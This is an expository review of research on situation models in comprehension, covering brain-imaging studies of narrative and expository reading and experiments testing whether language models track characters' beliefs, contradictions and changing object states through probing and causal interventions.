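In a film, a new event often starts with a new camera shot, so the match with human judgements might reflect only a change of picture. *The neural basis of event segmentation* (2025) controlled for shots, speech, other sights and sounds, and changes of location. Event boundaries still lined up with changes in activity patterns in the angular gyrus and precuneus.

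Baldassano and colleagues call these patterns situation models. The term fits in that the patterns last as long as an event does, and film and speech produce the same ones. But the researchers say it is still an open question which features of an event the patterns encode. The characters and locations in a scene only partly predicted the patterns. Viewers and listeners may also have shared something less specific, such as suspense at the same moments.

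### Texts without characters

Some of these regions are also active when we think about what other people believe or want, so they may be responding more to a story's characters than to its coherence. Moss and Schunn (2015), in *Comprehension through explanation*, avoided this problem by using science texts. They pooled three experiments in which 58 people read introductory passages on subjects such as pulleys, electricity and cell division. Participants paraphrased some texts and explained others to themselves, which meant linking sentences to each other and to what they already knew.

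In Kintsch's terms, a paraphrase requires a textbase, and self-explanation should build a situation model. The angular gyrus, the posterior cingulate and an upper part of the frontal lobe were consistently more active during self-explanation than during paraphrasing, and they were also more closely connected with areas that control attention and retrieval. This is some of the most direct imaging evidence for Kintsch's distinction, because the same readers did both tasks with the same kind of text. But the researchers had trained them to explain texts to themselves, so the result concerns effortful study more than ordinary reading.

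Moss and Schunn added that the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which many studies link to thinking about minds, had not appeared in their earlier work with science texts. However, the title of a 2020 paper by Jacoby and Fedorenko says that medial frontal regions for thinking about minds respond "even for expository texts". The boundary between building a coherent model and thinking about people is therefore still uncertain.

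### Shallow and deep understanding

Casto and colleagues propose that the language network recognizes words, works out how they fit together and combines them into an abstract meaning based only on patterns of language use. They call this shallow understanding and compare it to what early language models such as GPT-2 achieve. In their view, deep understanding requires the brain to pass this meaning on to other systems, a step they call exportation. Those systems build models of the people, objects and places in the text and connect them with knowledge, memories and perception.

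These systems are not specific to language, because pictures and real events engage them too. Casto and colleagues think that language always passes through the language network first, but that exportation may sometimes not happen, as when someone half-listens to a spouse complain about the day. They expect exportation more often when the text is longer than a sentence or so, and when the reader is alert, interested or knowledgeable about the topic. This resembles van den Broek and Helder's idea that how much work readers do depends on their standards of coherence.

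The order of events also resembles construction followed by integration, but only loosely. Casto and colleagues also expect information to flow back to the language network, so that the surroundings, the earlier text and general knowledge influence how it processes a sentence.

The evidence is strongest for thinking about other minds. The right temporo-parietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear, responds strongly when people read a passage that requires them to infer a character's belief. It doesn't respond strongly to a logically similar passage about a physical representation, such as a photograph. It also responds when people read the passage without having to answer questions, and when they watch silent films that call for the same kind of thinking.

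The evidence for the other systems is weaker. Regions that people use to reason about physical objects respond more to verbal problems about objects than to those about social situations. Descriptions of places seem to engage regions involved in navigation, but Casto and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. A 2004 study reported that words like "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated regions at or near those that move the mouth, arm and leg. Researchers still disagree about when this happens and whether understanding depends on it. A 2013 study found that people can understand descriptions of motion without activating the visual areas for motion.

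### One network or several

Casto and colleagues' list overlaps with the dimensions of the event-indexing model. Characters and their goals correspond to minds, place to navigation, and at least some causes to physical objects. If different systems track these dimensions, it is still unclear what combines them into one situation.

Many researchers have given this role to the default network. Thye, Ding and colleagues (2025), for example, in *Functional connectivity of semantic and default mode networks during narrative comprehension*, describe it as the system that maintains the model of the narrative while other areas decode the input. Casto and colleagues doubt that the earlier findings establish this. Recent work shows that the default network consists of two adjacent networks, one that deals with other people's minds and another that seems to deal with places. They have similar anatomy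 overall but are clearly distinct within each individual. Most of the earlier studies averaged many brains together, which blurs the two networks into one.

The network that seemed to integrate everything may therefore be two specialized networks, both active during a typical story. Casto and colleagues suggest testing whether a situation model arises when several systems coordinate, possibly with help from the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory. *Context modulates brain state dynamics and behavioral responses during narrative comprehension* reports that several subdivisions of the default network were active together while people listened to stories. This finding is compatible with either a single integrating network or two specialized ones, because specialized networks that cooperate would also be active together.

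Either answer could fit Kintsch's theory, which specifies how items support or inhibit each other but not where in the brain they are. A situation model spread over several systems, each with its own format, would be harder to reconcile with his assumption that the model is a single network of propositions.

### Looking for Kintsch's steps in the brain

Earlier researchers had tried to match the theory to the brain in more detail. They began with patients, often with damage to the right hemisphere, who could speak and understand sentences but had trouble making inferences and telling a coherent story. This suggested that the left hemisphere handles sentences and that using context also requires the right. Imaging studies did not readily confirm this, because even single words activated both hemispheres and texts did not always engage the right.

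Between about 2000 and 2010, several groups scanned people while they connected sentences, drew inferences or updated a situation model. They repeatedly found activity in a few regions, including the anterior temporal lobes, the left inferior frontal gyrus, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate. But nobody could predict which of these would appear in a given comparison, and scanning was too expensive for researchers to vary every factor as they do in behavioural experiments. The same data also supported different interpretations. One group proposed that the anterior temporal lobes combine words into propositions, and another that they integrate the text.

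One of Kintsch's former doctoral students, who took part in this work, concluded in 2024 that imaging results do not always match the predictions of models of discourse comprehension, and that the search for brain regions that carry out Kintsch's steps had not been very successful. The medial prefrontal cortex was a particular surprise because it kept appearing in studies of inference, although researchers knew it from work on emotion, the self and other people's minds, topics that theories of comprehension had largely left out. But imaging did support Kintsch's general view that comprehension draws on memory, knowledge, attention and the reader's goals rather than being a separate skill.

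### What activity in a region can show

Activity in a brain region is reliable evidence of a particular mental process only if the region does little else. Activity in the area that responds selectively to faces would be good evidence that a reader is picturing a character's face. The anterior cingulate cortex responds in so many tasks that its activity is weak evidence for any particular process. The default network has a similar problem, since it is also active when people remember their past, plan their future or do nothing in particular. Casto and colleagues therefore recommend studying specialized regions and locating them separately in each participant. They also look for a response to language that is clearly above the resting level and ideally about as strong as the region's response to other stimuli.

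Strong activity in a brain region, even a selective one, shows only that a process is under way. The same region could be active when a reader tries to picture a confusing description and fails.

Researchers can get closer to what a brain region represents by using a language model's internal vectors to predict the region's activity. *Contextual Language Representations Link Narrative Processing to Language and Literacy in Children* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 23 children who listened to a four-minute Cantonese story. The vectors, which represent the story so far, predicted activity in default-network areas, among others. But in the best-predicted quarter of brain locations, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was only .17. The vectors also mix wording, grammar and topic with whatever they contain about the situation, so predicting a brain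 area's activity doesn't show which of these the area shares with the model.

A closer test would keep the words almost the same and change the situation, as in the story where John puts on his sweatshirt or takes it off. If a region represents the situation, its activity pattern two sentences later should depend on whether he still has the sweatshirt with him. Researchers would also need to know whether each participant had understood the story. Casto and colleagues point out that there is no agreed behavioural measure of how deeply someone has understood a text, and without one it is hard to test whether deep understanding requires exportation.

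## Stories given to language models

In 2023 a group of cognitive scientists and neuroscientists argued that it was still unclear whether a large language model could build a reliable situation model, even of a short text. They based this partly on evidence that following a story seems to require brain regions beyond the language network. A system that only learns to predict words might lack what those other regions provide. They named two obstacles, which were that a model could take in only a limited amount of text at once and that it made mistakes people don't make, such as writing "The dog is brown" after "Arthur doesn't own a dog."

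Leading models can now take in several novels at a time, so the first obstacle has mostly gone. To study the second, researchers have used stories that psychologists wrote for people, in which a small change to the text changes the situation it describes.

### From readers to models

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so researchers can test it either by asking a question about a story and scoring the answer, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two continuations.

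In one story, David and Marta buy wine for a party, and David puts it in the garage. While he is out getting snacks, Marta moves it to the fridge. The text breaks off after "David thinks the wine is in the". The researcher looks up the probabilities of "garage" and "fridge" and takes the logarithm of their ratio:

log-odds = log₂(P(garage) / P(fridge))

If "garage" has a probability of .4 and "fridge" has .1, the log-odds are log₂ 4 = 2. A positive value counts as the answer "garage", which is correct because David doesn't know Marta moved the wine. In a second version he watches her move it, so the log-odds should be negative.

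Comparing the probabilities of different continuations suits base models, which have only learned to predict text. Small base models have trouble with the question format itself, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The method requires access to the probabilities, so researchers mostly use it on open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also records only a model's immediate prediction, so it doesn't measure how well newer "reasoning" models answer after writing out many intermediate steps.

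Researchers can question any model about a story, but its answers depend on how they ask. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 (2023) averaged 12.3 points in German and 8.9 in English on one story comprehension test. A model can also guess, and random guesses about whether a story contains a contradiction are right half the time. To guard against this, the prompt in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) asks a model that reports an error to quote the lines that introduce it and the earlier lines they contradict.

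The closest equivalent to reading time for a language model is perplexity, which measures how improbable a passage is according to the model. If the model gives every token in a sentence a probability of one in six, the sentence has a perplexity of 6. People tend to read more slowly where a language model assigns the text a low probability.

### Mary's order

Human readers slow down when Mary, a vegetarian, orders a cheeseburger. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) by de Langis, Öncel and colleagues tests whether language models also detect such contradictions. The researchers took 18 pairs of stories from a reading experiment by Rizzella and O'Brien and wrote seven more with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The two stories in a pair share a beginning, an ending and a critical sentence, and differ only in a passage before that sentence. In one pair, Tim puts on old faded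 jeans, which is odd only in the version where he is going to a formal restaurant.

The six models, two of them reasoning models, were open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 with between 7 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The researchers measured the perplexity of the critical sentence and asked each model to judge the story's coherence, using 30 versions of the prompt. They also trained probing classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether the story contained a contradiction, both at the end of the critical sentence and at the end of the story. The table shows how often, in percent, each method distinguished contradictory stories from consistent ones. Guessing would give 50.

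| Model | Classifier, critical sentence | Classifier, end of story | Perplexity | Model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85 | 67 | 88 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 82 | 88 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80 | 68 | 69 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96 | 82 | 83 | 71 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85 | 60 | 85 | 52 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84 | 63 | 77 | 74 |

Most of these models detect the contradiction in some way that doesn't affect their answers. The ratings show the same gap. On a scale from 1 to 7, Llama 3.1 70B gave the consistent stories 6.5 on average and the contradictory ones 4.6, but Qwen2.5 7B gave both 6.6. Asking for "true" or "false" instead of a number didn't help. The reasoning models sometimes objected to harmless details. Qwen3 8B, for example, called it a bit odd that a man named Bill exercises before and after his walks.

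The comparison is unfair to the models' answers, though. The researchers trained the classifier on labelled examples and applied it to the right sentence, whereas a model rating a story has to find the contradiction itself and decide how much it matters. One of the three wordings of the rating question asked about the story's quality, and a story with one contradiction might still be good. The human data are reading times, so we don't know how people would have rated the same stories. On perplexity, the measure closest to reading time, all six models matched the human pattern, assigning the contradictory sentence a lower probability.

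But a model could do that without a situation model. "Cheeseburger" is more likely to follow "junk food", as in the consistent version of the original experiment, than "vegetarian", whoever the vegetarian is. A better control would make Mary's sister the vegetarian, so that the word stays in the text but Mary's order is no longer strange. De Langis and colleagues also worry that the models may detect only that something is unexpected, since many good stories contain something unexpected too.

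The researchers also concluded that the models, unlike people, were more sensitive to clashes with a setting, like Tim's jeans, than to clashes with a character's traits, like Mary's order. The perplexities are weak evidence for the claim about models. In the 18 original pairs, a contradiction raised Llama 3.1 70B's perplexity from 6.3 to 11.7 in the stories about traits and from 16.0 to 31.3 in the stories about settings. The second rise is larger in absolute terms, but both are close to a doubling. For Qwen2.5 72B, the proportional rise is larger in the stories about traits. The classifiers did do better on settings. The human comparison averages over stories with and without a contradiction, so it can't show whether the two kinds of clash slow people down equally.

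Nobody seems to have repeated this study on the strongest models of 2026, and models as small as these are a poor guide to them. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), models had to work out which real event an allegory was about. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, got about 1 percent right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 45 percent and GPT-5 got 62 percent. When prompted to act as historians, they got 27, 65 and 93 percent. Researchers already trust newer models to find contradictions. *Lost in Stories* (2026) uses OpenAI's o4-mini to check long stories for inconsistencies and quote its evidence, though this use doesn't test the model's accuracy.

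### Washed and was washing

Word association is much less of a problem when the two versions of a story differ only in the form of a verb. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) by de Langis, Park and colleagues uses 16 such stories. In one, Rob "washed" or "was washing" the dishes while Alisha arranged flowers in a vase. After several sentences about Alisha's day, there is a loud noise. The vase is the more likely cause if Rob had finished, but it could be the vase or the dishes if he was still washing. The researchers tested GPT-4o (2024) and six open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters.

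In the first experiment, the models judged short statements about the result of an action. For example, if Lena ran down the stairs, she is downstairs, but if she was running down the stairs, she isn't there yet. The table gives the percentage of expected answers, averaged over the seven models.

| In the story | Statement | Expected answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena downstairs | true | 88 | 88 |
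| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena not downstairs | false | 89 | 93 |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena not downstairs | true | 18 | 71 |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena downstairs | false | 35 | 61 |

The models mostly treated an unfinished action as finished. They still did poorly when the researchers left out the rest of the story, by the end of which Lena has presumably reached the bottom, so the ending doesn't fully explain their errors. People also disagreed on these items, which may partly excuse the models.

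The second experiment replaced the probe words of human studies with fragments such as "A P _ _ _", which the model had to complete. One fragment could be completed with a word from the sentence about Rob. Right after that sentence, models often chose that word, and they chose it more often when the verb was "was washing" than when it was "washed". After the noise they chose it about a third less often, and the difference between the verb forms shrank. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models don't keep the unfinished event in focus as people do. They also warn that a model's attention differs from human working memory. A transformer can consult the whole text at every step, so an event doesn't drop out of reach as it can for a reader.

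The third experiment asked why there was a loud noise. Like people, the models attributed the noise to the dishes more often if Rob was still washing them, and larger models came closer to the human rate. When he had finished, about a third of people still attributed it to the dishes, but the models did so much less often. Perhaps people imagined a clean plate sliding off the rack. No model resembled people on all three measures. These results describe models from 2024 and may not hold for later ones.

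### Who knows where the wine is

The story of David and the wine is a false-belief task, which psychologists use to study how people reason about other minds. Wimmer and Perner introduced the format in 1983 with a story about a boy named Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard while he is out. None of the three-year-olds they tested pointed to the cupboard where Maxi would look, but 86 percent of children between six and nine did. The task is also a demanding test of a situation model, because the reader must keep track of where the object is, where it was, and who saw it move.

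In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that language models could solve false-belief stories, in which a character believes something untrue. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a research assistant wrote 40 new stories for him, and that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman replied the same year by altering such stories slightly. In a standard one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", so someone who finds the bag will expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often missed that the person could see the popcorn.

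A model may therefore give the right answer without representing the situation. The table lists four ways it might do so and a control for each.

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model met this story and its answer in training | Write new stories and, where the training data are public, search for them there |
| It learned a pattern: someone leaves, an object moves, the answer is the old place | Add a version in which the person watches the move |
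| It picks the place that the text names first or last, or the one it associates with the object | Name both places equally often and in every order, and use the same two places in both versions |
| A word in the question suggests the answer | End the same story with a different verb |

A model trained on hundreds of stories like Maxi's can apply the same answer to a new one, so using new stories doesn't by itself rule out a learned pattern. Fixed word orders are also a problem. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), Le and colleagues introduced a new benchmark in 2019 after finding that earlier ones contained regularities a program could exploit.

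The stories about David use all the controls in the table except the search of the training data. Trott and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios in 2023, each in 16 versions. The versions vary whether David sees the move, whether the last sentence has him think or act, and the order of the two places. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn added the search in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) and found none of the stories in the training data of OLMo, a family of models whose makers publish everything they train on.

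With these controls, most open-weight models do poorly. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 of them with 613 people. Only 14 models reliably took account of whether the character had seen the move. The models' average accuracy was 56 percent and the best model's was 74.5 percent, compared with 83 percent for people. Larger models did better, by about eight points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

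The control for wording shows why an average can mislead. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models, comparing endings like "David thinks the wine is in the" with endings like "David goes to get the wine from the". Here are the percentages of correct answers for two sizes of OLMo 2 after the first phase of training, which taught them only to predict text.

| What David knows | Ending | OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 32B |
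|---|---|---|---|
| He didn't see the move | "thinks" | 94 | 98 |
| He didn't see the move | "goes to get" | 54 | 83 |
| He saw the move | "thinks" | 19 | 35 |
| He saw the move | "goes to get" | 90 | 75 |

The third row shows that after "thinks" the 13-billion-parameter model nearly always favours the old place, whatever David saw, so the first row alone would wrongly suggest that it had mastered the task. Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace this to ordinary usage. People tend to say "Alex thinks Bo went to the store" when they doubt that Bo did, so a model can learn from text to associate "thinks" with being wrong. Human readers have the same bias, and Trott and colleagues found that its size in people falls in the middle of the range for models. Unlike people, these models mostly lack a strong enough grasp of what David saw to outweigh the bias.

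Reasoning models have made a similar mistake. On one benchmark built from such stories, OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high effort, got 99.5 percent of the false-belief questions right but only 28.5 percent of those in which the character knew the truth. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), by de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, reports these figures, which Kim and colleagues first published in 2025. The older GPT-4o got 38.5 percent of the same false-belief questions right and 80.5 percent of the others.

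### Several questions about one scene

A person with a situation model of David's kitchen can use it to answer many questions, and the answers will agree with each other. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested language models for this consistency in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. They added four questions to each of the 192 stories: where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, who put it in the first location and who moved it to the second.

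They also tested copies of the models saved at different points in training, to see which ability came first. The OLMo 2 models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, were trained on four to five trillion tokens. The Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters, were trained on only about 300 billion. On the false-belief stories, only the two larger OLMo models rose above chance, and only late in training. The largest Pythia model stayed at chance, although it is almost as big as the largest OLMo model. In these tests, a model needed both size and a large amount of training text to rise above chance.

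The 13-billion-parameter OLMo model learned to report where the object was, and who had moved it, earlier and better than it learned to deal with false beliefs. This is the order one would expect if beliefs build on a model of the scene. But the model went wrong on other facts about the same scene:

- Asked who had put the wine in the garage, it favoured Marta, although it was David. It still did so when the researchers reworded the questions to differ only in the place.
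- After "Marta thinks the wine is in the", it favoured the garage, although Marta had moved the wine to the fridge herself.
- It was more likely to get Marta's belief wrong in the stories where David hadn't seen the move, which has no bearing on what Marta knows.

The first error is the most telling because it looks more like the result of several partly separate habits than of a single representation of the scene. David expects to find the wine in the garage because he put it there, yet the model can often predict where he will look without being able to report that he put it there. Later training on instructions and human preferences improved the model's answers when David didn't see the move and the ending didn't use the word "thinks", but the effect of that word remained.

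The model is from late 2024 and fairly small, so the result doesn't show that larger models have the same fault. The method is more useful than the score, because memorizing the answer to one question won't make the answers to five questions consistent with one another.

### The same tests on stronger models

De Haan and colleagues gave false-belief stories to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and a version of Claude, which they tested with and without its reasoning steps. Every model answered the standard stories perfectly, and only Grok 3 mini made a mistake on harder ones about what one character believes another believes. Claude's reasoning sometimes identified a story as a classic false-belief test, so these scores alone can't rule out that the models relied on a learned pattern.

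The researchers therefore also used altered stories in the style of Ullman's. They wrote new ones because his are online and may have entered the training data. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes the misleading label himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. With reasoning, Claude got full marks on 10 of the 14 altered items and zero on the other four. GPT-5 got full marks on eight. These are large gains over GPT-3.5, though the test is small.

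The four items Claude failed came from two changes to the story, and no model got full marks on any of the four. One change made the container transparent, as in Ullman's story. The other put the object on top of containers instead of inside them. For example, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and while he is away Lin moves it onto a suitcase in the same room. Claude concluded that Adu would look on the chest, but the expected answer is that he will see the flower on the suitcase when he comes in.

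De Haan and colleagues think these stories are hard because the reader has to picture the scene. The sentences about turtles on a log also tested what people infer from "on", and people didn't always work out the layout either. But Claude called this story, too, a classic false-belief task, so it may have applied the familiar pattern without considering what Adu could see. Asking first whether Adu can see the flower from the door could separate the two explanations. If a model answers yes and still predicts that he will go to the chest, it has worked out the scene but not used it.

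## What language models represent inside

Researchers examine language models' internal activity as well as their answers, because answers alone can mislead. A model might use shortcuts to answer questions about a story, and although controls can rule out particular shortcuts, nobody can list every one it might have learned. A model can also represent more than its answers show. In the study of Mary's cheeseburger by de Langis and colleagues, the models' internal activity often distinguished contradictory stories from consistent ones better than their ratings did.

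Each layer of a transformer modifies the vector of every token. Components called attention heads do part of this work by copying information from one token's vector into another's, and a model with eight billion parameters can have a thousand of them. After the last layer, the vector of the final token determines what the model predicts next. Researchers can record these vectors and overwrite them while the model is running.

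### Reading the contents of a beaker

A probing classifier learns to read a given fact from a model's internal vectors. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used one to test whether two early language models, BART and T5, kept track of a changing situation. Some of their texts list the contents of each beaker in a row, then give instructions to drain, pour and mix without stating the results. In others, a player in a text adventure might take the key out of a chest, which leaves the chest empty although no sentence mentions it.

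The classifier had to recover the final state of each beaker or object from the vectors of the words for it. This is possible even when those words come at the start, because the part of BART and T5 being examined reads the whole text at once, so later instructions can affect the vectors of earlier words.

Such a classifier has to be simple, because a powerful one could work out the contents of the beakers by itself, and its success would then show nothing about the language model. Li and colleagues used a linear classifier, which can do little more than add up weighted numbers. They compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on a network with random weights, and with the accuracy of assuming that nothing in the text ever changes. The table gives the percentages correct for T5.

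| Method | Single beakers | All beakers in a text | Single objects in the game | Whole state of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Classifier on a random network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume nothing changed | 62.7 | 0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

The bottom row makes the scores for single beakers and objects less impressive. Most things in these texts don't change, so copying the opening description gets most of them right. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster showed in 2023 that most of the reported accuracy came from these trivial cases. The scores for whole states are better evidence, because assuming that nothing changed almost never gets a whole state right.

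*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) describes a stricter task that Kim and Schuster designed. The model is given a text that lists the contents of seven boxes, followed by one to twelve operations that change them, and has to state what each box contains. The researchers separately score the boxes that no operation affected. Models of that time did poorly on the boxes that were affected, though training on computer code helped. The 2026 study of entity tracking reports that sufficiently large models now do better than people at a similar task with ordinary stories.

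Even a good probing classifier shows only that the information is there. To test whether the model uses it, Li and colleagues wrote two texts that began with the same beakers, one ending with the first beaker emptied and the other with the second. They ran the model on the first text but replaced the vectors describing the second beaker with those from the other run, a combination no text had produced. If the vectors represent what is in the beakers, the model should now behave as if both were empty and not suggest pouring from either. About 75 percent of the instructions T5 wrote were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 38 and 29 percent in the two original runs. For BART, the share was 58 percent, compared with 20 and 16.

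### Paul, George and the telephone

Replacing vectors in this way is a causal intervention. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and two colleagues, 2023) applied the method to pronoun puzzles much like Kintsch's courtroom example. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" is Paul, but if the last word is changed to "available", "he" is George. Grammar doesn't settle it, so the reader has to know something about telephone calls. The study used ALBERT, a model that guesses hidden words, as BERT does. The researchers hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities the model gave to "Paul" and "George" in its place.

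The intervention works like this, with invented probabilities:

1. Run the model on the "successful" sentence. Suppose it gives "Paul" a probability of .6 and "George" .2, a ratio of 3.
2. Run it on the "available" sentence and record the vector of one word at one layer, for example "call" at layer 8.
3. Run the "successful" sentence again, but at layer 8 replace the vector of "call" with the recorded one. Let the remaining layers continue as usual.
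4. Compute the ratio again. If "Paul" now has .3 and "George" .6, it has fallen to .5, and the answer has flipped. Dividing 3 by .5 gives an effect of 6. If the ratio is still 3, the effect is 1, and nothing in that vector mattered to the answer.

Because the word "call" is the same in both sentences, its vector can differ between the runs only if information about "successful" or "available" has reached it from the end of the sentence. The researchers could map where that information went by repeating the procedure for every word and layer.

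In the early layers, swaps affected the answer only at the changed word. Swaps at other words began to matter in the middle layers, and swaps at the two names from about layer 9. Of the model's 64 attention heads, 23 contributed measurably. Some moved information from the last word to other positions in the sentence, others passed it on to the two names, and in the last layer one head linked the hidden pronoun to one of the names.

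Yamakoshi and colleagues added two controls. Swapping "available" and "accessible", which mean the same here, had no effect. They also wrote versions that grammar alone can settle, such as "They tried to call George but ___ weren't", with the last word, the usual clue, hidden. In these, information went more directly from the verb to the pronoun. The longer route therefore seems to be for the puzzles that need knowledge of the situation.

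They were cautious about calling this a situation model. A model might have learned that "tasty" goes with pies more than with boats, regardless of the rest of the sentence, although a further analysis made this unlikely. They also noted that a very minimal situation model would be enough to work out what a pronoun refers to. The map describes only pairs that ALBERT solved, and ALBERT wasn't good at the task. It got both sentences right in 31.5 percent of the pairs, compared with 51 percent for GPT-4, 67 percent for GPT-4 when it reasoned step by step, and 94 percent for people.

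Swapping one component at a time can also mislead researchers. If two heads do the same job, replacing either one changes nothing, so the researcher misses both. If several heads work only in combination, each looks essential.

### Who poured the coffee

More recent studies examine both what information is copied and where it goes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses stories about two people working in a restaurant. Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes is in her container, Llama-3 70B answers "coffee."

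According to Prakash and colleagues, the model labels the characters, the containers and the drinks by order of appearance. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels of Carla and her container next to the label of the drink. When the question mentions Carla and the container, the model uses their labels to find the matching drink, then retrieves the word "coffee". They call this a lookback.

To test the account, the researchers wrote another story in which Carla comes first and fills her container with tea. They copied the vector of the prompt's last token from that run into the run on the original story. When they copied it at layer 56 or later, the answer changed to "tea". This is not very informative, because by then the model has already found its answer, which the copying simply carried across. When they copied it at a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer".

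That answer is wrong in both stories, but it makes sense if the copied vector represented something like "the first drink", because the first drink in the original story is Bob's beer. A predicted third answer is much harder to explain away than a flipped answer, which could result from moving the answer itself. The researchers found the effect consistently in 80 stories that the model had answered correctly.

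A model would keep such labels because it processes the story before the question, and the labels let it find each detail later. If the text adds that Bob can see what Carla does, a further lookback retrieves information about Carla when the question is about Bob's beliefs.

But order of appearance turned out to be only part of the explanation. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models longer lists and designed the texts so that different kinds of label would lead to different answers. Their original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about Tim. In the other text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie and Pete loves jam, and the question is about Ann. The table shows what the model should answer about the original text after the researchers copy a vector from the run on the other text into the run on the original.

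| What the copied vector picks out | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Whatever the second person loves | jam |
| Whatever Ann loves | ale |
| The word "pie" directly | pie |

All three answers occurred in models from 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 items, position controlled the answer for the first and last items but accounted for only about 20 percent of the models' behaviour in the middle, where they relied more on the other two kinds of label. A formula that combines all three kinds of label reached 95 percent agreement with the models' predicted probabilities.

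The earlier interventions had worked partly because each list had only two items, so every item was either first or last. "Pie" also needed a separate check. It is the correct answer to the question in the other text, so the researchers might again have carried over a finished answer.

### An updated scene or a late search

In Kintsch's theory, a reader integrates each new sentence into a network that represents the whole situation so far. The findings about labels don't show whether language models do anything similar. A model could store who has which drink and not connect those facts until someone asks about them.

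The best evidence comes from texts in which things change. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used Kim and Schuster's boxes. For example, a jar is in Box 2 and a peach is in Box 1, someone removes the jar and puts a watch in Box 1, and the text ends with "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained two kinds of probing classifier on the vector of that last "the". For the model CodeLlama 13B, classifiers trained to read every object's location got less than 30 percent right for the objects in the text, where chance was about 12 percent. Classifiers that only had to tell whether an object was in Box 1 got nearly 90 percent right, where chance was 50 percent.

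If the model had kept an updated picture of all the boxes, the classifier should have done much better on the first task. The researchers also found no sign that the model worked through the operations on Box 1 one by one in successive layers. They concluded that it gathers the relevant facts all at once when the question arrives. The classifier's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing, since the model may encode it in a way that a linear classifier can't read. But the researchers also tried the vectors of other tokens, and none worked better.

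Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested whether a language model rebuilds the whole scene after a change, a hypothesis they took from Johnson-Laird's idea of a mental model. They put a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, then told the model to swap the contents of R and S. If the model rebuilt the scene after the swap, replacing its internal vector at the end of the swap instruction with one from a run with a different scene should change its answers about all the boxes. The replacement affected only the box named in the question, and less strongly than a replacement at the point where the model gives its answer.

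According to Oh and Demberg, when a text says that two boxes swapped contents, the model keeps its representation of the original contents unchanged and redirects the search. If Boxes R and S were swapped, it answers a question about Box R by looking up what was originally in Box S. In a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89 percent of the answers right, compared with 100 percent for the full model and 34 percent for random sets of 38 heads. The texts involved only one swap among lettered boxes, so a story could well require a different method.

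Tang and colleagues found that when CodeLlama reads "Remove the jar from Box 2", it marks the jar as removed without connecting the removal to Box 2. The mark then makes "jar" a less likely answer to any question. This does no harm in the original task, where each object is in only one box. The researchers predicted that it would cause errors in other texts, and wrote new ones to check. The table shows how often two models wrongly left out an object, in percent.

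| Text | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Someone removes "the hat" from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84 | 49 |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Someone removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56 | 27 |
| Someone removes the peach from Box 1, then puts a peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62 | 1 |

When the researchers erased the mark in the cases that had gone wrong, CodeLlama included the hat in its answer again in up to 66 percent of its cases. The internal finding, the prediction and the partial repair are stronger evidence together than any one of them would be alone. They also show a drawback of storing facts separately. A reader with a single picture of the boxes would know that taking nothing out of Box 0 does not change what is in Box 3.

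The same study gives a clear example of information that a model doesn't use. A probing classifier could detect that an object had been removed using either the object's vector or the box number's vector. But erasing this information from the box number's vector did not change the model's answers about removed objects.

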